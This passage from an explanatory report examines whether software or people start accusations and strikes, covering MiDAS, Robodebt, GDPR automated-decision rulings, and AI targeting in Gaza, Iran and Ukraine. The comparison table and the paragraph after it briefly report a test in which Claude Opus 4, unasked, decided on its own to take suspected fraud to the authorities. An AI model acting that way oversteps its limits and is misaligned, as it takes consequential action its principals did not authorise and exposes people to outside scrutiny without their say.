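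In the most serious known failure of this arrangement, OpenAI did not warn the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people. Its automated systems flagged the user in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Staff reviewed the account, closed it and considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold for doing so. The user carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI gave the police the information afterward and later relaxed its threshold.

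The case shows that human reviewers can be wrong to reject a machine's suspicion. It does not by itself show that the threshold was too high, because that depends on how many other users said similar things and never hurt anyone. A lower threshold might have prevented the attack, but it would also send police to the homes of more people who had only written something disturbing.

### Who moved first

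The four definitions from earlier give the following results.

| Case | Timing | Difference | Reasons | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence search (Chatrie) | The officers who picked his phone | The police and Google's records | The police, from his movements | The police, who chose the place and time |
| Face match (Murphy) | The software | The software, the company's staff and the police | The software's match and a prompted witness | The company for the question, the software for the name |
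| Abuse images (Wilson) | The software | The software and the investigator | Google's employees, then the investigator who looked | Google's employees, who classified the images |
| Passenger criteria | The software | The software and the reviewer | The reviewer, if the review was genuine | The officials who set the criteria |
| Xinjiang platform | The software | The software and the police | The software, unless officers found grounds of their own | The authorities, who defined suspicion |
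| Claude Opus 4 test | The model | The model | The model | The testers for the situation, the model for the question |
| Tumbler Ridge | The software for the closed account, nobody for a police inquiry | The software and the staff | The staff who read the conversations | OpenAI, which set the threshold |

Tumbler Ridge has two entries under timing because a flag counts as a first move only if it leads to action. The software's flag led the company to close an account, but it didn't lead to a police inquiry. If the staff had called the police, the software would have made the first move in that inquiry too.

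People chose at least the general question in every case except the Claude Opus 4 test. Google's employees decided which images were illegal, and European officials decided which travel patterns deserved attention. Even in Xinjiang, the authorities decided what to treat as suspicious. The testers did not ask Claude Opus 4 to look for fraud. They gave it the opportunity and some general values, and it decided for itself that what it had found should go to the authorities.

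## Penalties and official decisions that an algorithm starts

In most of the cases above, software flagged a person and humans then decided what to do. Michigan's unemployment office and Australia's welfare department let software declare that people owed money and start the collection process.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs, began using a $52 million computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. In outline, it handled a suspected fraud like this:

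1. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information.
3. If no answer came within ten days, or if the program treated the answer as an admission, it recorded a finding of fraud.
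4. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal.
5. After that, the agency could demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take it from wages and tax refunds.

Some of the discrepancies came from the program's own arithmetic. It could spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week of that quarter, so someone who had earned all the money before losing her job seemed to have hidden wages while claiming benefits.

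InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer told a court the agency had also used MiDAS to re-assess claims going back another six years. The program could therefore flag people long after they had stopped claiming, without a tip or complaint from anyone.

The program, rather than a person, started the case at the first step by picking out a claimant. In many cases it also made the decision at the third step. The agency's own count distinguishes these cases from those with staff involvement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Of roughly 50,000 cases under review, the computer had decided more than 20,000 alone. It had identified the other 28,000 or so, but staff had some involvement in them.

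The agency reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. Nearly everyone MiDAS found guilty without human help should not have been. The 93% doesn't apply to all claims, since most claimants were never accused. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a similar figure that the state auditor had found earlier, with only 8% of appeals ending with the fraud finding upheld. Appeals alone would be weak evidence because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but the agency's review did not depend on who had complained.

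Involving staff was not much of a safeguard, because many of the fraud findings they took part in were still wrong. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the completed review covered 62,784 findings, of which the algorithm had made 40,195 alone. Of these, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings in which a person had played some part. The comparison is rough because staff may have received different kinds of cases.

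It was mostly the accused and their lawyers who noticed the errors. Some of the accused learned of the finding against them only when the state took their tax refunds. The agency had laid off many of the staff who might have seen the pattern. Its penalty and interest fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, which could easily be mistaken for success at catching fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

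The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, and a federal settlement later made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*). Compensation took much longer. In the state courts, Michigan first argued that the accused had missed the six-month deadline to sue. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this in April 2019, ruling that the six months began when the claimants' money was seized, not when the notices were issued (Gorchow, 2019, *Those Wronged By Unemployment System Get Their Chance*). In July 2022, in an opinion by Justice Cavanagh, the court allowed them to seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, but it covered only about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the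 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight. The tax office usually has only a total for the year. For years, a computer had compared welfare and tax records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but the welfare department had enough staff to pursue only about 20,000 of them. An officer would contact the recipient, and could ask the employer for payslips, before deciding whether there was a debt.

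The scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took most of this work away from officers. From 2016 the system itself sent letters asking recipients to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they did not reply, or could not document what they had earned in each fortnight, the system divided that figure evenly over the period of employment. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and recorded any difference as a debt. The department recovered the money from later benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors. At its height the system issued about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officers had previously dealt with in a year.

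Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights, then gets no shifts for the next 13 and claims a benefit, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would count A$1,000 as concealed income in every fortnight of her claim. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need unemployment benefits. The judge who approved the first settlement thought this should have been "obvious" to the government, according to The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021).

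The burden of proof shifted to recipients without any change in the law. The department still had to establish that a debt existed, but in practice it treated the average as proof unless the recipient produced payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter, or whose old employer had closed, could end up owing money because they had not supplied these records.

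It is less clear than in Michigan that Robodebt took the first step away from humans, because the matching computer had already started many of the 20,000 cases that officers used to pursue. Robodebt removed the officer who decided whether a discrepancy was worth pursuing and then looked for evidence. The computer's first step had been fairly harmless while someone had to establish that a debt existed before demanding repayment.

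Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for debts without new legislation. Recipients and their advocates complained publicly from late 2016, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, began ruling that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings or change the scheme to comply with them. It did not concede the point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

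A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It found that the proposal had reached cabinet without the warning that it needed new legislation, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness had become apparent. By this account, the main failure was that officials had the relevant information and carried on. An added approval step might not have helped if the approving officers had also been instructed to accept averages.

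When the judge approved the first compensation settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. That settlement paid out about A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, relying on what the commission had since uncovered. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out a new settlement of A$548.5 million including costs, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

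### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. European regulators said in 2017 that the rule still applies if a human gives the decision only a "token review".

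The word "solely" creates an obvious difficulty because companies can divide a decision between them so that each appears to do only half. Schufa, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. When an applicant with a bad score asked for an explanation, Schufa described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It could say that it had refused nobody a loan, and the bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision.

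An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought this would leave a gap in protection. He reasoned that if the score largely settles the bank's answer, the bank's own step is a formality, and the applicant is already affected when the score is issued, according to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024). In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it.

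The ruling places the legal decision at an earlier step, closer to when a machine singles somebody out. In the fraud unit, the software's proposal could itself be the decision if officers relied on it heavily. The proposal would also need to have a significant effect, and the resulting letter threatening the claimant's benefit probably counts as one.

In 2020, the Hague District Court considered a similar question about SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked official databases and produced reports on people worth investigating for possible fraud. Human rights groups argued that submitting such a report was an automated decision. The court agreed that a report significantly affected the person's private life, but found that it had no legal effect and did not decide whether Article 22 applied. It stopped the system because the legislation revealed too little about how SyRI worked. After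 Schufa, the groups' argument would be stronger.

"Draws strongly" is unquantified, though, and a poor guide to whether a person or the software starts a case. If the fraud unit's officers rejected three proposals in four, the agency could reasonably say that its staff do not draw strongly on the software, even though the software might still start most of the cases. Another unit's officers might check every file and approve 95% of proposals because the software is good. They would seem to draw strongly on it, even though they made each decision themselves.

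### The drivers' cases

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings on software that managed drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The most useful ruling concerns drivers whom Uber had in effect dismissed for suspected fraud by deactivating their accounts. Uber's software looked for suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków, Poland, was also involved.

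The court looked at what these people had contributed. Biber notes that the messages to drivers were general and mentioned no particular conduct. Uber also described deactivation for fraud as an automated decision in its privacy statement. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so Article 22 applied.

Under this approach, the wording of the fraud unit's letters matters. If the letter prompted by the neighbour and the letter prompted by the software use the same stock wording, a court may doubt that an officer thought about either. A letter that identified the undeclared account would be much better evidence of a human decision. The weakness of this approach is that software can now write a specific, plausible reason for each claimant, which an officer can sign without reading. Courts would then need other evidence, such as how long officers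 kept the file open.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for similar conduct. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were deactivated. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

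The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions to deactivate drivers before they took effect, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). She did not object to Uber using software to choose which drivers to suspect. Uber could have kept using software to start every case if a human had properly reviewed the decisions.

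Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that companies can escape Article 22 by setting up a review department whose staff have little time or power. He cites social media moderators, who see only the posts that software sends them. The Amsterdam rulings partly address his concern, since a powerless department is no longer enough to avoid the article, but they do not address his other complaint, that reviewers never see what the software passed over.

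### Meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The new rules took full effect in February 2026.

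These rules are more permissive than the EU's. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by machine if it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and has a person intervene if they ask. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. MiDAS claimants could also appeal, but such safeguards do little good if the notice goes to an account nobody reads.

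The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome. This must happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Having designed the system is not enough either, which fits the reply to the regress argument, because the designer has no particular person in mind.

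The ICO has also looked at employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of them believed that people were making the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical manager who studies the candidates the software marks green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. These rejections are automated decisions, and only the green candidates get a human one, although the same manager clicks the button for both groups. Whether a person really decides can therefore vary from case to case, as can whether a person or the software moves first.

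Under the ICO's criteria, an officer in the fraud unit who clicks "approve" without opening the file would not be meaningfully involved in the decision, but one who reads the file and agrees would be. The guidance gives a very similar example, in which an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, which seems right, even though the system started the process.

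The draft has a more worrying gap, because it says that a system makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Robodebt also applied a simple rule set by humans, dividing a year's income by the number of fortnights, so a government running something similar might argue that officials had made the decision and the computer had only done the sums. The argument should probably fail, because the draft also says that evaluating personal information counts as a decision, and ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that a system need not be complex to fall under the rules. But the income averaging that did the damage in Robodebt is hard to classify as either applying a rule or evaluating personal information.

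The guidance may still change. A statutory code will follow, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Ministers can also define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Act sets different standards for different agencies. If the fraud unit were investigating crimes under the police rules, it could withhold the usual safeguards to avoid prejudicing a case, provided that a person meaningfully reconsidered the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as automated if someone had to press an "approve" button, even if they did so without thinking.

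### A duty to ask about the system

Once a person is meaningfully involved, the British safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply, even if software shaped the result. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) proposes to fill part of this gap with an older rule of public law, which requires officials to obtain the information they need to answer the question before them. The rule comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which an education minister had overruled a local council because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. The House of Lords held that he had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it could.

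Huq argues that when an official relies substantially on AI, this duty should cover both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The fraud unit's officer, or at least the agency, would have to know how often the software's proposals are wrong. The agency using MiDAS could have found this out in the first few months by reopening a few hundred files.

However, the duty sets a fairly low standard. Public bodies mostly decide for themselves how much to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this is demanding enough for AI. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about it. Neither view does much to help a claimant who doesn't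 know that software picked her out, since she would have no reason to ask what the agency knew about it.

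## Strikes on targets that an algorithm proposes or selects

Workers whom Michigan's computer wrongly accused of fraud could appeal, and some eventually received compensation. People targeted by a missile have no chance to appeal, so the law of war relies mainly on checks that attackers make beforehand.

Software, rather than a person, can single out the target of a strike in two ways. A commander may activate an autonomous weapon system, which then finds and attacks a target that no person chose. Or a decision support system may propose a person or building as a target, which a crew attacks with an ordinary bomb once an officer approves. In the second case, somebody has a chance to look at the target and refuse.

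### Why the law separates the two routes

According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), armed forces everywhere define a weapon in much the same way, as something meant to injure people or damage objects. Targeting software does not fit that definition because it produces only information, and at least one human decision comes between that information and a strike. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to review the legality of new weapons. It is therefore unclear whether software that only recommends targets needs the same review.

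Separating targeting software from autonomous weapons makes sense if a person actually decides whether to strike. If an officer approves whatever the software proposes, the software and the bomb together do what an autonomous weapon does, even though neither is classified as one.

Diplomats in Geneva have run into this problem while trying to define autonomous weapons. Their draft text of June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Some delegations would prefer "or" to "and", because "and" would let a state keep a system outside the definition by leaving one of the three functions to a person who approves the machine's proposals without checking them. Others fear that "or" would cover weapons already in lawful use. Sari would drop "identify" and read "select" as covering the whole process of narrowing down possible targets,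 and thinks this would also deal with nominal human approval. That seems doubtful, because Sari would keep an exception for systems whose users determine the "specific target or group of targets", and an officer who signs a list without reading it could claim to have determined every target on it.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole AI-assisted kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring targeting software under the rules for weapons. But a kill chain also includes radios, maps and lawyers, and a rule that covers all of these may be difficult to apply to any of them.

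### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the same treaty requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take every feasible step to check that their targets are military. Most lawyers also regard this duty as customary law, which binds countries outside the treaty, such as the United States.

When diplomats negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically bear this duty. The dominant view now is that it can extend to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Under the British manual, the duty depends on whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. An officer who may reject a proposed target clearly has some. If superiors expect the officer to sign every proposal, the duty presumably rests mainly on those superiors.

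States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do, not on one fixed threshold.

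Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information about the possible target, assesses how reliable that information is, and decides whether the target is legally a military one. The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the thing about to be hit is the thing that passed the other checks. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets, for example, someone still has to establish that the shape on the screen is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

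In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, lawyers may approve a target weeks ahead on the basis of a file. The crew must then make a "positive identification" just before firing, and only this step completes the duty to verify the target. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, no person makes this identification, and the operator has no particular object to identify when switching the weapon on. Sari concludes that the operator cannot complete the verification at activation and that the weapon must finish it.

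This contradicts the ICRC's view that humans must make every legal judgment about an attack by the time they activate the weapon. Sari replies that if only humans may verify targets, and they cannot finish doing so before activation, then every autonomous weapon is illegal. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC and those states should give up the claim that machines may never carry out a legal assessment.

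The ICRC could reply that the law requires only feasible verification. In a patch of open sea that contains only warships, a careful check of the area and the type of target might be enough. Sari would probably answer that the duty to verify continues until the moment of attack, so something must still be checking in case a fishing boat enters the area.

Weapons differ in how much of the targeting they do themselves. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries an explosive charge, circles over an area and listens for radar signals. If a signal matches one in its library of hostile air-defence radars, it dives onto the source. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, uses a camera and machine learning to recognise types of target. A pilot normally assigns each bomb its target. The bomb's maker has said that the user's policy determines whether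 it may attack something else when it cannot find that target. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for two kinds of vehicle, ranks those it finds and chooses among them.

The table applies Sari's division to these two weapons. Its last column extends the analysis to a list that a person approves.

| Part of the duty | Harpy | Independent version of the SPICE-250 | Approved list |
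|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon, from radar signals | The weapon, from camera images | Mostly the software, from surveillance data |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon, to a standard that people set | The weapon, using features it has learned | The reviewer, if there is time |
| Legal judgment | People, for the whole category | People, unless the weapon can adjust the category | The reviewer, for each target |
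| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which must also track the target | The crew that attacks |

The Harpy's task is fairly easy because it recognises hostile radars by the signals they must emit to work. The SPICE-250 relies on appearance, and a vehicle can look like a mobile missile launcher without being one. In principle, people have the most to do when targets come from an approved list, but they do much less if the reviewer has only a few seconds and the crew only confirms that it has found the right address.

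A further rule forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Weighing the two requires knowing what the target is and who is near it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which takes time. It can make the comparison itself, which current systems cannot do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

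Sari would allow a machine to perform all four parts of verification if it is accurate enough and if the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Where people can feasibly check a target and would do it better than the machine, the law still requires them to. But what counts as "feasible" depends partly on military needs, including speed. An army that reorganises and buys software to attack faster makes human checks less feasible, and so could reduce its own legal duty to carry them out.

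### The American directive

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets" without further operator input once activated. This includes systems that an operator can override, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

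The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) when the revised version came out. It also does not define "appropriate". That flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a drone, but it also makes the policy hard to violate. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same weakness as the Geneva draft, because an operator who clicks on a name supplied by software has arguably "selected" it.

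Officials have contradicted each other about the policy. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium that it was no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. In a later statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement, as Horowitz has pointed out.

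A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the new version put weapons into service faster, shortened their testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The memorandum followed a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier in the year. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company because it would not remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

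The Senate Armed Services Committee responded with its own proposal in its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The committee broadly supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. But its proposal would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and of failures and near misses. The proposal would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

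The House committee's version deals more directly with the gap between the two routes. It would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, because lawmakers were worried about AI that generates lists of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The House's approach is better suited than the Senate's to a system like Maven, described below, which never fires anything. The Senate's demand for records would be more useful for finding out afterwards who chose a target.

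### A reported change in doctrine

*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a revised joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. Under the existing procedure, a human operator initiates each action. The new doctrine reportedly envisages systems in which AI could initiate some steps while a human supervises.

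Much depends on which steps the software starts. Software that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious lorry has started a step in the targeting process, but an attack may never follow. If the software nominates the lorry for attack and a strike results, it has made the first move against the lorry. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That is compatible with the reported change, since a program that proposes a target and waits for approval does not strike anything by itself.

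The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The operators of a Patriot air-defence battery can confirm each shot or let the battery fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three men aboard.

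On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had not been trained well for false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. A human approved the shot, but the machine had misidentified the aircraft, and the crew had little means of checking the identification.

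The other case, on 2 April, involved an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original directive, recounts in the book *Army of None* (2018) that a battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and when an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, it fired. The F/A-18 was in the interceptors' path. By this account, the officer meant to prepare the battery to fire and did not realise that the order would make it fire.

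The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software and that the system's procedures were largely automatic. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The batteries' success against the nine missiles is therefore weak evidence of how often they misidentified aircraft.

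### Lavender

The best-known case of the second route is Lavender, a program the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the signs, such as frequently changing phones, from people the army already believed to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

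According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved the use of Lavender's lists. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program alerted the army when a target went home, and the air force often bombed the house. The officers said that the army at one stage allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

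If one in ten of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list was wrong, the program marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The number who died as a result is unknown, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. Checking the target's sex might catch a woman using a militant's phone, but it would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had similar habits. In Sari's terms, the officer who made that check barely assessed the reliability of the information and left the legal judgment to the program's score.

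The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts must independently examine each target. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has an interest in denying what they said. The two accounts may well describe the same software, because a program that cross-references phone records could produce a ranked list of suspects. But they cannot both be right about the analysts, because a 20-second check is not an independent examination by any ordinary standard.

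People chose the general question and set the score above which someone counted as a target. The officers said that this threshold changed, and that lowering it produced more names. So the army could increase the number of targets without anyone choosing whom to add.

### Maven and the Iran campaign

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon program to find objects in drone footage. Its successor, the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines several kinds of intelligence on a digital map. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), by March 2026 every American regional command was using the system and the deputy defense secretary had decided to fund it permanently.

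The United States attacked Iran in late February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces were using AI. Cooper said that it could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. CNN reported that Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." In these statements, neither man said who proposed the targets. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

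American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes such a pace as impossible for humans alone, but warns that people have misunderstood AI's part in the campaign. The number does not show where the targets came from, because planners can spend years preparing a list of air bases and missile sites and then attack them all on the first day. It would be better evidence of machine selection if most of the targets had been new.

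On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, many of them children. Some critics blamed AI. The military's use of AI in the campaign is well established, but there is no firm evidence that AI proposed the school as a target. The New York Times reported in March that American investigators had blamed outdated intelligence in a preliminary inquiry, because the building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The Pentagon was still investigating later that month.

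The explanation about old data, if correct, does not show whether a person or software first proposed the target. Analysts may have put the base on a target list years earlier and failed to update it, which would be a human error in which AI played little part. Or software may have found the old entry in a database and proposed it, and an officer may have approved the proposal without looking at a recent photograph. In that case the error in the records would still be human, but the software would have singled out the building. A record of who or what nominated the target would show which happened, and the Senate committee's bill would require the military to keep such records.

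Critics at a Washington hearing in September raised a broader concern that people may be unable to keep up with the targets that AI produces, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This could be true even if AI had nothing to do with Minab. In March a defence official said that staff might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system and ask it which to strike first, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). Humans would vet the answer. If people drew up the original list, they would still have made the first move against each target, but the model would influence which targets the military attacked.

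### Drones in Ukraine

In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets without human help. The makers of the drone, the Saker Scout, said that it could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, such as tanks, and that the army had used it in autonomous mode on a small scale. If so, it was probably one of the first weapons to choose and attack crewed vehicles by itself on a battlefield. The evidence was the company's own account, which did not include a flight record or a confirmed death, and companies have a reason to exaggerate their products' abilities.

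Much more commonly in Ukraine, a pilot selects a vehicle on a screen and locks the drone onto it. The drone then flies the last stretch by itself, so Russian jamming of the radio link no longer matters. Here the human makes the first move and the machine only carries it out. But if the drone loses the vehicle behind trees and locks onto another, the machine has made the first move against the second vehicle, though the wreckage would look the same as if the pilot had chosen it. A camera system likewise makes the first move against a stranger when it mistakes him for a wanted man.

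### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one.

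The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what a large majority wants. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference therefore gave its group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result diluted.

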